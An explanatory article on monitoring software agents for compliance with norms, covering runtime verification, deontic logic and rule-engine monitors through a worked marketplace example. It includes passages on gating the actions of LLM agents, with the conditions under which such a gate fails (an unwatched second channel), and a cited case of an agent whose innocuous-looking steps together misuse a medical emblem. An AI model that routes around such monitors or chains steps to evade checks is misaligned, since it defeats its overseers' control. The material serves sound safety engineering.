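# Monitoring whether software agents comply with norms: how rules over events detect violations

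## What does it mean to monitor a software agent for compliance?

Norm monitoring means checking whether an agent follows a set of norms. A norm is a rule about what agents must, must not or may do, and agents are able to break it. A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions to reach a goal. For example, it may haggle over a price, book a courier or answer a customer without a person approving each step. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact. Many such systems are open, meaning that agents from different builders can join and leave, and the operator does not know how those agents work inside.

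Compliance monitoring takes much of its method from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks individual runs of a system against a required property. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and returns a verdict. A trace is the sequence of events recorded so far, and an event is any time-stamped occurrence that the monitor can record, such as a message, an action or a clock tick. The trace is finite, but the run usually continues after the monitor has read it. If a buyer paid an hour ago and the goods have not shipped, the seller may still ship them on time or may never ship them. Leucker and Schallhart therefore ask for at least three possible verdicts: true, false and inconclusive.

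Norms state what an agent must do (obligations), must not do (prohibitions) or may do (permissions). *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026) gives two examples of prohibitions. Voting rules may forbid the chair to close a ballot before a set time has passed, and a trading site may forbid merchants to send the same consumer repeated unsolicited quotes within a short period, with suspension as the penalty. A description of how chairs and merchants actually behave could not replace these rules, because what agents do can differ from what they ought to do.

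### A marketplace with four norms

Take an online marketplace where a seller agent handles orders from buyers. Four norms apply to it:

- **N1.** Once a buyer has paid for an order, the seller must dispatch it within 48 hours.
- **N2.** From payment to dispatch, the seller must not disclose the buyer's address.
- **N3.** The seller may disclose the address to the courier assigned to that order.
- **N4.** If the seller violates N1, it must refund the delivery fee within 24 hours.

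N1 is an obligation and N2 a prohibition. N3 is a permission, and it makes an exception to N2. N4 is a repair obligation, a duty that arises only because another norm was violated. The marketplace keeps a log, with times in hours:

| Hour | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Buyer pays for order 1 |
| 3 | Marketplace assigns a courier to order 1 |
| 5 | Seller sends the address for order 1 to that courier |
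| 20 | Buyer pays for order 2 |
| 30 | Seller sends the address for order 2 to an advertiser |
| 50 | Seller dispatches order 1 |
| 60 | Seller dispatches order 2 |
| 70 | Seller refunds the delivery fee for order 1 |

A person can read this table and form an opinion in a minute, but a program needs more help. The two orders overlap, so the monitor has to apply each norm to each order separately (each application is a norm instance). The log contains messages with an address in them but no entry labelled "disclosure", so something must connect those messages to disclosure. The log also contains no clock ticks, although two of the norms have deadlines.

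The messages at hours 5 and 30 look much alike on their own. To judge either, the monitor needs a record of which order the address belongs to, who received it, whether the buyer had paid and whether the goods had left. This dependence on history is common. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that organises medical evacuation flights. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds a mention of ammunition to the free text of the cargo manifest, and then sends the aircraft over the line. Each step would pass inspection alone, but together they put ammunition on an aircraft flying under a protective emblem.

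### Regimentation and enforcement

A designer who wants agents to respect a norm can use regimentation or enforcement. Regimentation makes a violation impossible by blocking the action. Enforcement lets violations occur, detects them and responds, for instance with a fine or an expulsion. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in Villata's special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), note that regimentation can work inside the agent, through its decision-making, or outside it, by ignoring forbidden actions or undoing their effects. Enforcement requires that the system be able to observe the violation. For example, a traffic authority can fine speeding drivers only if it can measure their speed.

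*Norms in Multiagent Systems*, by Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, states that prevention requires full control over the agent that the norm addresses, but one of the paper's own examples shows that this is somewhat too strong. In AMELI, a platform for electronic institutions such as auction houses, each outside agent communicates only through a "governor", a component that filters out illegal messages. The platform does not control the agent, but controlling the channel is enough to stop a forbidden message. The marketplace could regiment N2 in a similar way, by keeping buyers' addresses on its own servers and releasing each one only to the right courier.

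*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) works out what such a gate can guarantee. Its software, AgenticRV, watches agents that run on language models and can hold certain operations, such as a call to an external tool, until a monitor has judged them. Let *u* be the sequence of effects completed so far, *x* the effect the agent proposes next, and *L* the set of acceptable sequences. *L* contains the empty sequence, and every beginning of an acceptable sequence is also acceptable. The gate releases *x* only if *u* followed by *x* belongs to *L*. A refused action leaves *u* unchanged, and a released one extends it to another member of *L*, so by induction the sequence of completed effects always stays in *L*.

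The proof rests on four assumptions:

- every effect passes through the gate;
- decisions and effects happen one at a time, so that the gate judges the true *u*;
- the gate rejects every unacceptable candidate;
- a rejection, or a failure of the gate, really does stop the action.

A seller with a second, unwatched route to the advertiser defeats the first of these.

Obligations are harder to regiment. A seller breaks N1 by doing nothing, so there is no action for a gate to hold back. As Tina Balke and colleagues explain in the opening chapter of Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), a fence and a ticket gate can keep people without tickets off a railway platform, but no barrier can make an autonomous agent act. The designer can attach consequences to the omission or have someone else perform the action. For example, the marketplace might ship all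 goods from its own warehouse, though N1 would then no longer be a norm for the seller.

Even where blocking is possible, it may be a bad idea. Alechina and her co-authors list a significant loss of autonomy as one of its effects. Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, considers a smart home with a rule against opening windows while the air conditioner is on. Locking the windows would frustrate the residents and could be unsafe, because the designer will not have thought of every exception. But a blocked agent can still complete its task if it can try something else. In simulations by Kekatos and colleagues, a planner that did not know the rules reached a violating state in most missions without blocking and in none with it. Four out of five episodes in which the system blocked an action still ended in a compliant outcome.

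A system that blocks actions must also distinguish attempts from effects. If the marketplace blocks a seller's message to an advertiser, the address stays private, but an audit should still show that the seller tried to send it. Ferrando points out that a monitor whose rule forbids the attempt itself will correctly stay in its violation state permanently. A system that refuses every request during that state will therefore refuse proper requests too.

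### Checking the program and checking the run

Anyone who has a program's code can try to verify it before it runs. The best-known automatic method is model checking, in which an engineer builds a model of the system and a tool examines every run the model allows. A positive result covers runs that have not happened yet. Runtime verification checks only one run, either as it happens (online monitoring) or from a recording (offline monitoring), and gives no assurance about any other.

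Checking one trace takes much less computation than checking every trace a system could produce. Leucker and Schallhart compare the two tasks for nondeterministic finite automata, a standard way of describing sets of traces. Deciding whether a given trace belongs to the acceptable set is NLOGSPACE-complete, which means that the memory required grows only with the logarithm of the input size. Deciding whether one automaton accepts every trace of another, the central problem in model checking, is PSPACE-complete, a strictly harder class.

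In an open system the comparison hardly matters, because the marketplace operator has no code from which to build a model and sees only a seller's messages and shipments. Testing does not need the code, so the operator could send a new seller some trial orders. Criado rules out testing along with model checking, arguing that nobody can predict the behaviour in advance. It would be fairer to call testing weak evidence, because it covers only the cases somebody tried and the seller's owner may replace the program afterwards. Only what the seller did with a particular order can settle whether it complied with N1 on that order.

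Organisations often have limited control over the language models they pay for. Kekatos and colleagues observe that defence users buy models as components, which then change on the vendor's schedule. Users still control the interface between the agent and the systems it acts on. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes static verification of a whole pipeline as currently impractical when the pipeline contains a large language model. It recommends using runtime verification alongside static methods.

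Monitoring is also useful when the code is available. The real program may differ from the model used to verify it, and the environment may not behave as the proof assumed. Leucker and Schallhart suggest monitoring even proven properties as a second check on safety-critical systems.

### The parts of a monitor

A working monitor needs an event source, a norm store, a reasoner and a report.

The event source turns activity into records. In Ferrando's design, small adapters attach to the places where an agent calls a tool or exchanges messages with another agent, and each event carries an identifier, its source, its kind, a timestamp and data. The trace follows the order in which events arrive, which may differ from the order of their timestamps. Some records are stronger evidence than others. For example, a model's statement that a manager approved an action is not evidence that the manager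 did. No later part can restore what the source leaves out. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which applies a monitoring engine to attack traces from existing security benchmarks, reports that the method's usefulness depends as much on what the trace contains as on how rich the specification language is.

Monitoring deadlines requires a separate source of events, because no agent sends a message when 48 hours have passed. Checking every open deadline every second takes a lot of computation when there are many of them. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues propose that the platform provide a clock that sends a signal when a deadline passes. They also propose an alarm for actions. The enforcing agent registers the actions to watch, and the platform alerts it when one of them is about to start, is under way or has finished.

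The norm store holds N1 to N4 in a form a machine can execute. For each new event, the reasoner works out which norms now apply and to whom, and compares what has happened with what those norms require. Kouvaras and colleagues insist on execution at run time because the system must determine while it is running whether an agent is complying and whether to respond.

A report that gives only the verdict "violation" is of little use to the person who must decide on a fine or a refund and may have to defend that decision. Kekatos and colleagues require each refusal to cite the obligation it rests on and the supporting evidence. In the marketplace, that would mean citing the norm, the order and the log entries. Runtime verification in the strict sense ends with the report, and another component handles any sanction.

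### Why, what, who and how

*Monitoring Norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) organises its survey of the field around four questions: why monitor, what to monitor, who does it, and how.

According to the survey, monitoring is needed because agents are autonomous. If a system could prevent every violation, nobody would need to look for one. Monitoring comes before any decision about sanctions, and expecting to be watched can also affect behaviour. The survey gives the example of a museum that forbids visitors to touch the exhibits. The rule depends on visitors believing that a violation will have consequences, and without monitoring they would have little reason to believe it.

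What to monitor depends on the norm. Some norms concern an agent's own reasoning, and checking them requires access to its internals. Norms between agents, like the four in the marketplace, concern outward behaviour, so a monitor can look at states (the order is still in the warehouse at hour 49) or actions (the seller sent this message). Dastani and colleagues find that research on agents has mostly dealt with states, and suggest that recognising actions is harder. A monitor may also miss much of what agents do. For example, a seller could read an address out over the telephone, and the marketplace's log would contain no record of it.

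The monitor may be a central service, a group of cooperating monitors or the agents themselves. A central service is a single point of failure, and it collects everybody's data in one place. Several cooperating monitors avoid both problems but need extra communication and coordination. Agents that monitor each other have their own goals, which may give them a reason to report inaccurately.

The monitoring method usually depends on the language used to write the norms. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (2024) lists three methods that come with their formalisms: rule engines, which fire rules whenever their conditions hold; the event calculus, which projects the effects of events forward in time; and model checking for temporal logic. In a 2018 review, Dastani and colleagues found that most architectures for norm-governed agents gave monitoring an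 important place in the design, but few included a working monitor.

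## How is a norm written so that a violation can be computed?

Before a monitor can compare a norm with events, the designer has to split the norm's wording into parts. Notations differ, but most use some or all of six parts: the kind of norm, its bearer (the agent it binds), an activation condition, the content it requires, forbids or allows, a deadline or other event that ends it, and the consequence of a violation. The four marketplace norms split up as follows, where *o* stands for any order:

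| | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Obligation | Prohibition | Permission | Obligation |
| Bearer | Seller | Seller | Seller | Seller |
| Activation | Buyer pays for *o* | Buyer pays for *o* | Marketplace assigns a courier to *o* | Seller violates N1 on *o* |
| Content | Dispatch *o* | Disclose the buyer's address | Disclose the address to that courier | Refund the delivery fee |
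| End | 48 hours after payment | Dispatch of *o* | None stated | 24 hours after the violation |
| If violated | N4 applies | None stated | Cannot happen | None stated |

An agent cannot violate a permission. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, concludes that permissions affect compliance only indirectly, for instance by showing that no contrary prohibition applies.

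Few published notations have all six parts. *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines* (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2013) covers only obligations and needs just a trigger, a content and a time to fulfil it, so N1 becomes (paid, dispatched, 48). *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) adds the cost of the penalty, which an agent can weigh when deciding whether to comply. *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management* (De Brito, Hübner and Boissier, 2019) uses a borrowed notation that also has a repair condition and a time limit for the repair. In its example, a driver must not cross a red light while driving, and if he does, he must pay a fine before time 500.

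A monitor can detect a violation of an obligation to do something only if the obligation has a deadline. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk give the example of a seller who must hand out a receipt after payment, with no time stated. The seller can always say the receipt will come later, and no finite trace can prove otherwise.

### One norm, many instances

The monitor makes a norm instance by copying the norm and replacing its variables with particular values. The payment at hour 0 creates the instance "the seller must dispatch order 1 by hour 48", and the payment at hour 20 creates "the seller must dispatch order 2 by hour 68".

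Without variables to identify each order, a monitor can count the dispatch of one order as the dispatch of another. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) defines an obligation by a trigger, a requirement and a deadline, all written as propositions without variables. An obligation to achieve something is satisfied if, for every state where the trigger holds, the requirement holds in that state or a later one, and the deadline has not come first. Suppose the trigger is "a buyer pays", the requirement is "the seller dispatches" and the deadline is 48 hours after payment. If the seller dispatches order 1 at hour 50, within 48 hours of the payment for order 2, the monitor would count order 2 as dispatched while it was still in the warehouse.

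Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star*, require every variable in the required action to also appear in the activation condition. If N1's condition mentioned a payment but no order, one payment would oblige the seller to dispatch every order that could exist. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) checks that the activating event happened after the norm was created, so a marketplace that adopted N1 this morning could not use it against a seller whose buyer paid yesterday.

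### The states of an instance

An instance begins as inactive and changes state when an event or the clock makes a condition true. For an obligation with a deadline and a repair, the transitions are these, with *p* as the hour of payment:

| From | To | Condition | Under N1 and N4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Active | The activation condition becomes true and the content is not already achieved | Buyer pays at hour *p* |
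| Active | Fulfilled | The bearer achieves the content by the deadline | Seller dispatches by *p* + 48 |
| Active | Violated | The deadline passes without the content | Hour *p* + 48 passes with no dispatch |
| Violated | Repaired | The bearer completes the repair in time | Seller refunds the fee by *p* + 72 |
| Violated | Expired | The time for repair runs out | Hour *p* + 72 passes with no refund |

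The instance for order 1 becomes active at hour 0. Hour 48 passes with no dispatch in the log, so the seller has violated N1. The goods leave at hour 50, two hours late. The refund at hour 70 comes two hours before the limit and changes the instance's state to repaired. The instance for order 2 becomes active at hour 20 with a deadline at hour 68, so the dispatch at hour 60 fulfils it.

Without a clock signal at hour 48, the monitor would detect the violation only at hour 50, though it could still record the correct time for the violation.

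"Active" corresponds to the inconclusive verdict of runtime verification. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* has no such verdict, because it evaluates complete traces and treats every unsatisfied obligation as violated. If its definition were applied to the marketplace log at hour 10, a seller who still had 38 hours left would count as in violation.

Published life cycles divide the states differently. De Brito and colleagues use a single state, "deactivated", both for instances that the bearer fulfilled and for those it violated and then repaired. Orders 1 and 2 would therefore end up in the same set, and a marketplace that wanted to rank sellers by punctuality would need another record. They use "failed" for the state labelled "expired" in the table above. Akaichi and colleagues call an obligation expired as soon as its deadline has passed, whatever the bearer did. In their hospital example,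 a doctor has 12 hours after a patient's discharge to sign a report and signs it after two. Their software later lists the obligation as both fulfilled and expired.

Small differences in wording can reverse a verdict. Akaichi and colleagues' formal definition counts an obligation as violated if the deadline has passed and the record doesn't show the action being performed. Under that definition, order 1 is in violation from hour 48 until its late dispatch at hour 50, and after that it no longer counts as a violation. The algorithm in the same paper also treats performance after the deadline as a violation, so order 1 would still count as one. A monitor needs the algorithm's version, because otherwise any seller could clear its record by performing late.

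### Achieving something and maintaining something

N1 is an achievement obligation because it requires the seller to do something once before a deadline. A maintenance obligation requires a condition to hold throughout a period. Many prohibitions have this form, including N2, which requires the seller to keep the address undisclosed from payment to dispatch.

Governatori defines a violation of each by comparing two functions over a trace *t*. Force(*t*, *k*) is the set of obligations in force at step *k*, and State(*t*, *k*) is the set of facts that hold after that step. Suppose that an obligation with content *o* is in force from step *n* to step *m*:

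- The bearer violates an achievement obligation if *o* is missing from State(*t*, *k*) for **every** *k* from *n* to *m*.
- The bearer violates a maintenance obligation if *o* is missing from State(*t*, *k*) for **at least one** *k* from *n* to *m*.

This difference determines when the monitor can reach a verdict. It can report that the seller has fulfilled N1 as soon as the goods leave, but it can't report a violation until the deadline. With N2, it can report a violation at the first disclosure, but must wait until dispatch to report that the seller complied.

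Governatori also defines punctual obligations, which are in force for a single step. His examples come from the Australian telecommunications industry's 2012 consumer code. A supplier must acknowledge a telephone complaint immediately (punctual) and an email complaint within two working days (achievement). While a complaint about a disputed sum remains unresolved, the supplier must not take credit action over that sum (maintenance). Governatori translated the code's section on complaints into 176 rules by hand and counted 90 distinct achievement obligations, 11 maintenance obligations and 5 punctual ones. This is only one section of one code, but it suggests that a monitor for such rules will mostly be tracking deadlines.

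A notation built for one class of norm can sometimes express another. Every norm in De Brito and colleagues' notation contains a condition to maintain. A designer can write N1 in this notation by making "no more than 48 hours have passed since payment" that condition and letting dispatch end the obligation.

### Actions and states

The content of a norm can be an action, such as dispatching the order, or a state, such as the order being out of the warehouse. Usually the action and the state occur together. But if a thief takes the parcel at hour 10, the order is out of the warehouse even though the seller has not dispatched it. A norm over states would then count as fulfilled, but a norm over actions would not.

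Actions also take time, so *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* distinguishes an obligation to start an action before the deadline from an obligation to also finish it by then. For N1, the designer has to say whether "dispatch" happens when the seller prints the label or when the courier takes the parcel.

A norm can combine states and actions. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) uses the example of robots that must not move into occupied offices. The condition is a state (somebody is in the office) and the content is an action (moving in).

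A monitor reads a state mostly by sensing it, but may have to infer an action from several observations. This helps explain why Dastani and colleagues found more research on states than on actions. The neglect of events is inconvenient for business and legal uses, which normally record what agents did as a sequence of events. The marketplace is easier to monitor than most cases because its own software records payments and dispatches as they happen.

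A state can stand in for an event if it records that the event has occurred. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk use states as triggers for this reason, and regard them as the more general choice. But a state can stay true, and a simple monitor will then apply the rule again at every moment and keep moving the deadline. In their example, people must leave a building within 10 minutes if the alarm rings, and the deadline keeps moving for as long as the alarm rings. The same would happen to N1 if its trigger were the state "order 1 is paid", because that remains true after hour 0.

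Hindriks and van Riemsdijk use a relation that specifies which norms block others. The first application of the alarm rule blocks later ones, so they don't move the deadline. Because the deadline sometimes should move, they add another relation for cancellation. For example, if a person announces over a loudspeaker that everyone has 10 minutes to leave, and repeats it two minutes later, the new deadline arguably replaces the old one.

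### What the designer has to decide

Two designers can agree on the wording of N1 and still program different norms, since the wording leaves some questions open. Governatori's classification is useful mainly because designers have to answer those questions to classify the norm. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) uses the same classes.

**Does early performance count?** Governatori calls an obligation preemptive if the bearer can fulfil it before it comes into force. One of his examples is an Australian money-laundering law under which the authorities must receive a report on certain movements of cash before the cash moves. In the telecommunications code, he classed 41 of the 90 achievement obligations as preemptive.

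Suppose a seller trusts a regular buyer and sends the goods before payment. If early dispatch does not count, the payment creates a duty to dispatch goods the seller has already sent, and 48 hours later the monitor reports a violation. N1 should therefore be preemptive, so that early dispatch counts. De Brito and colleagues' activation rule has the same effect, since it creates no instance of an obligation if the condition that would end it already holds.

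It is less clear whether a repair should count if it is made before the violation. Governatori writes a rule under which a restaurant that fails to display its alcohol licence must pay a fine, and he makes the fine non-preemptive so that nobody can pay it in advance. The same choice for N4 would stop sellers from buying permission to be late, but a seller who expected a delay and refunded the fee at hour 40 would have to refund it again after hour 48. A marketplace that wants sellers to admit delays early might prefer to count the first refund.

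Some duties still hold after they are violated, and others end. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) illustrate the difference with an unpaid invoice and a wedding cake in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*. A customer who misses the payment date still has to pay, but a baker who misses the wedding has no reason to deliver the cake, because the guests have gone home. Governatori later called a duty that survives its violation "perdurant".

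Governatori and colleagues build both cases from small rules. One rule starts the duty, another ends it after performance, and a third records a violation if the duty is still in force when the deadline has passed. The first rule puts the invoice duty in force from receipt with no end date, but the cake duty only until the wedding. In the invoice example, it is easy to set the check for a violation one day too early. The customer has 30 days to pay, but payment ends the duty only from the following day, so the rule checks on day 31. A check on day 30 would penalise a customer who paid that day.

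In the marketplace, the choice changes the meaning of the late dispatch of order 1:

| | Duty survives | Duty ends at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 48 | Violation | Violation |
| Hours 48 to 50 | Seller owes the dispatch and the refund | Seller owes only the refund |
| Dispatch at hour 50 | Ends the duty to dispatch | Has no effect under N1 |
| If the seller had refunded the fee but never dispatched | Seller would still owe the dispatch | Seller would owe nothing more |

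The verdict at hour 48 is the same in both columns, so a test that checked only for violations would not show which version the programmer chose. For N1 the duty should remain in force after the violation, because the buyer has paid for the goods and presumably still wants them. The six states above do not capture this choice, so a monitor must record separately whether a violated duty is still in force.

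It must also store the deadline separately from the end of the duty. Under Governatori's formula for a surviving duty, the bearer violates the duty if, at some step while it is in force, the bearer has not yet performed it. Taken literally, this would make order 2 a violation almost immediately after payment. His explanation makes clear that the step is the deadline, but a program needs this specified explicitly.

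Governatori calls a trace strongly compliant if it contains no violations, and weakly compliant if the bearer has compensated for every violation. Considering N1 alone, order 2 is strongly compliant, and order 1 becomes weakly compliant with the refund at hour 70. A marketplace can use weak compliance to decide whether the seller still owes anything, but it will also want to know about the violation when deciding which sellers to recommend.

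Compensation is itself an obligation, so an agent can violate it too, and then compensate for that violation. Governatori writes such sequences as chains, in which each obligation comes into force only if the bearer violates the one before it. Under his recursive definition, a compensation counts if the bearer fulfils it or compensates for failing to. He notes that a designer who wants a stricter definition can remove the second option.

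This definition gives an awkward result when the original duty still applies after a violation, because it depends only on the listed compensation. A seller who refunded a small delivery fee but never sent the goods would have compensated fully for breaking N1. The designer can fix this by including late dispatch, with its own deadline, in the compensation.

The monitor also has to match repairs to violations. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) does this by comparing the number of repair actions on a path with the number of violations still awaiting repair. Counting works for identical fines. But if a seller is late with two orders and refunds one delivery fee, the count doesn't identify which order the refund was for, so the refund event should name the order.

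### Why deontic logic alone gives no verdict

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its standard form adds an operator O to ordinary logic, and O*d* means that *d* ought to be the case. O*d* is usually interpreted to mean that *d* holds in every ideal world, one where all obligations are met.

This logic does not represent time. Suppose the seller must dispatch order 1 within 48 hours, and let *d* mean that the seller has dispatched it. At hour 1, the seller ought to dispatch the order but has not done so, which gives O*d* and not-*d*. If the order still has not been dispatched at hour 49, the same two formulas hold. A monitor that relies on them must therefore either report a violation at hour 1, 47 hours before the deadline, or never report one. Redefining *d* as "the seller dispatches within 48 hours" does not solve the problem, because something outside the logic must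 then work out whether *d* is true.

Researchers have combined deontic logic with temporal logic, which can express that one thing must happen before another. Governatori and colleagues point out that the usual formula for a deadline identifies the violation but does not specify what happens next, including whether the duty still applies.

Repair obligations cause another difficulty, known as the contrary-to-duty problem. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) gives the general pattern: *a* is obligatory, and if *a* is false then *b* is obligatory. N1 and N4 fit it. Let *d* now mean that the seller dispatches on time, and *r* that it refunds the delivery fee. A designer could write N4 in either of two ways:

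- **If not-*d*, then O*r*.** Once the seller is late, O*r* follows. O*d* is still true, so in every ideal world the seller dispatches on time and refunds the fee anyway, which nobody intended.
- **O(if not-*d*, then *r*).** This follows from O*d* alone, whatever *r* means. It would be equally true if *r* meant that the seller keeps the buyer's money. And when the seller is late, the formula does not yield a duty to refund.

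Adding one more norm makes the first version contradictory. Suppose a seller who dispatches on time ought to keep the fee, written O(if *d*, then not-*r*). Together with O*d*, this gives O(not-*r*). The late dispatch gives O*r*. Standard deontic logic does not allow something and its opposite both to be obligatory, yet the three norms are sensible. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm devised the best-known example of this kind, about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours, ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them if he stays at home.

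The marketplace avoids the contradiction because the duty to dispatch on time runs until hour 48 and the duty to refund begins only then. But some repair obligations apply at the same time as the duty whose violation triggers them. Suppose the marketplace adds a rule that a seller who discloses an address must at least encrypt the message. Encrypting the disclosure implies disclosing, so standard deontic logic concludes that the seller ought to disclose, which N2 forbids. Timestamps do not resolve this conflict, because both rules apply to the same message.

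A monitor that works with norm instances does not draw that inference, so it avoids the contradiction. It records a violation of N2, activates the duty to encrypt, and checks the message against each norm separately. Logicians have also changed the logic. *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic* (2021) makes obligations conditional on circumstances, adds an operator for reparation, and attaches time intervals to norms, so that a trace can satisfy or violate them.

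## How do if-then rules turn raw events into violations?

The state of a norm instance changes when a condition is met, so a programmer can write each change as an if-then rule. A production system is a program that runs many such rules over a shared set of facts, called its working memory. The *if* part of a rule describes facts that must be present or absent, and the *then* part adds or removes facts.

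The engine works in a cycle, which Forgy (1982) describes in *Rete* for OPS5, an early rule language. It finds the rules whose conditions match the facts in working memory, selects one, and fires it by carrying out its *then* part. The cycle repeats until no rule matches. Because each firing changes the facts, one rule can set off another. For example, one rule can infer a disclosure from a message, and a second can infer a violation from that disclosure.

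A condition such as "the seller has not dispatched order 2" holds when working memory contains no dispatch of order 2. The engine treats any event missing from the log as not having happened, which is safe only if the log is complete.

### Matching only what has changed

The simplest engine compares every rule with every fact in each cycle. Forgy reports that some systems spent more than 90% of their running time on matching. The Rete algorithm avoids most of this work by storing partial matches from one cycle to the next.

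Rete turns the rules' conditions into a network of small tests. Some tests check a single fact, for instance whether it is a message and whether it contains an address. Others join two facts that must share a value, such as a payment and a message about the same order. Each join stores the facts that have reached it from either side. Rules that begin with the same tests share that part of the network.

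When the buyer pays for order 2 at hour 20, the payment passes its own tests and is stored at a join. When the message arrives at the other side of the join at hour 30, the engine compares it only with the payments stored there and finds the one for order 2. The message fails the first test on any branch about refunds, so the engine does no further work there. Removing a fact sends a similar signal through the network, which deletes the stored matches that depended on it.

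The savings depend on the rules. In Forgy's best case, the time for one firing does not depend on the number of facts and grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. In the worst case, the time grows in proportion to the number of rules, and the number of stored partial matches can grow as the number of facts raised to the power of the number of conditions in a rule. Norm rules should produce few partial matches, because their conditions usually share an order number, so each message pairs with one payment. Forgy warns that Rete is inefficient when most of the data changes in every cycle, but a monitor rarely has this problem, since each event adds a few facts to a large store.

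Drools, a widely used open-source engine, originally ran on Rete. Its current manual, Apache KIE's *Drools rule engine*, describes a successor called Phreak, which queues changes and delays matching a rule until all of that rule's inputs have data.

### From a message to a violation

The marketplace log contains messages, but N2 forbids disclosure. A constitutive rule connects the two by stating that one thing counts as another. Alvarez-Napagao, Aldewereld and colleagues, in *Normative Monitoring* (2011), built a monitor that runs constitutive rules and norms in the same engine. In their example, driving faster than 50 km/h counts as breaking a traffic convention if the driver is in a city. Each of their constitutive rules has a raw fact (the speed), an institutional fact (the broken convention) and a context (the city).

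A rule C1 could state that, in the context of a marketplace order, sending someone a message containing the buyer's address counts as disclosing the address to that person. If sellers started sharing addresses through calendar invitations, the operator could add a second counts-as rule without changing N2.

A norm in this monitor has an activation condition, a maintenance condition (which must stay true to avoid a violation) and a deactivation condition. The designer can write N2 as follows:

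- **Activation:** the buyer has paid for order *o* and the seller has not dispatched it.
- **Maintenance:** the seller has disclosed the address for *o* to nobody except the courier assigned to *o*.
- **Deactivation:** the seller has dispatched *o*.

The full definition also includes a subject, a target and a deadline, but the rules for changing an instance's state do not use the deadline directly. Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues assume that the maintenance condition becomes false when the deadline passes. For N1, the maintenance condition would be "48 hours have not passed since payment".

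The monitor keeps the current facts and three sets of norm instances: active, violated and fulfilled. Seven rules update them:

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Event | An event arrives | Add its content to the facts |
| 2. Counts-as begins | The raw fact and the context hold, but the institutional fact is missing | Add the institutional fact |
| 3. Counts-as ends | The raw fact holds, but the context no longer does | Remove the institutional fact |
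| 4. Activation | The activation condition holds, the instance is not active, and the norm is not a repair norm | Add the instance to the active set |
| 5. Violation | The instance is active, it is not in the violated set, and its maintenance condition is false | Move it to the violated set and activate any repair norms |
| 6. Fulfilment | The instance is active and its deactivation condition holds | Move it to the fulfilled set |
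| 7. Repair | The instance is in the violated set and its repair norm is fulfilled | Remove it from the violated set |

The payment at hour 20 adds a fact through rule 1, and rule 4 then activates N2 for order 2. At hour 30, the seller sends the address to the advertiser, and three rules fire:

1. Rule 1 adds the fact that the seller sent the advertiser a message containing the address for order 2.
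2. Rule 2 applies C1 and adds the fact that the seller disclosed the address for order 2 to the advertiser.
3. Rule 5 finds that N2 is active for order 2 and that its maintenance condition is false, because the advertiser is not an assigned courier. It moves the instance to the violated set.

The seller violated N2 on order 2 at hour 30. The message at hour 5 also produces a disclosure through rule 2, but its recipient is the courier for order 1, so the maintenance condition stays true and rule 5 doesn't fire.

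N1 goes through the same rules. A clock event at hour 48 makes N1's maintenance condition false for order 1, and rule 5 records the violation and activates N4 in one step. After the refund at hour 70, rule 6 marks N4 as fulfilled and rule 7 removes order 1 from the violated set. That set therefore contains only violations that have not yet been repaired.

The published rules also need a small correction, because rule 4 does not check whether the seller has already violated the instance. After hour 30, order 2 is still paid for and not dispatched, so rule 4 activates N2 for it again. Rule 5 ignores the new copy because the violated set already contains the instance. When the goods leave at hour 60, rule 6 adds the instance to the fulfilled set, and the monitor then lists N2 on order 2 as both violated and fulfilled. To prevent this, rule 4 should also check the violated set.

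### Moving the rules into an engine

To run the monitor, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues translate the seven rules into production rules. They store set membership as facts, such as "N2 is violated for order 2", and do the same for the links between norms and their conditions, so the same general rules work for every institution. A parser generates the extra rules that detect when a particular norm's conditions hold, and a running Java program can add them without restarting the engine. An agent or a separate monitoring agent can query the results.

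The Drools code follows the translation almost word for word, but the translation differs from the original rules in two ways. First, its production rule for violations requires the norm to have a repair norm. N2 has none, so the rule would never fire for N2, and a monitor that copied it exactly would miss the violation at hour 30. Second, the production rule leaves out the check for an earlier violation. For a norm with a repair, the activation and violation rules could then keep triggering each other for as long as the violation continued.

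Both faults are easy to fix, for instance by restoring the check and activating repairs in a separate rule. But they would be hard to find by reading N1 to N4, because those norms are correct. A designer should test the general rules with at least one norm that has a repair and one that has none. Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues illustrate their monitor with the traffic example and give no measurements of its speed or accuracy.

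### Timers and exceptions in T-NORM

*A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* presents T-NORM, a notation that handles deadlines directly. Its main example is the rule that anyone who drives into Milan's limited-traffic area between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. must pay 6 euros within 24 hours.

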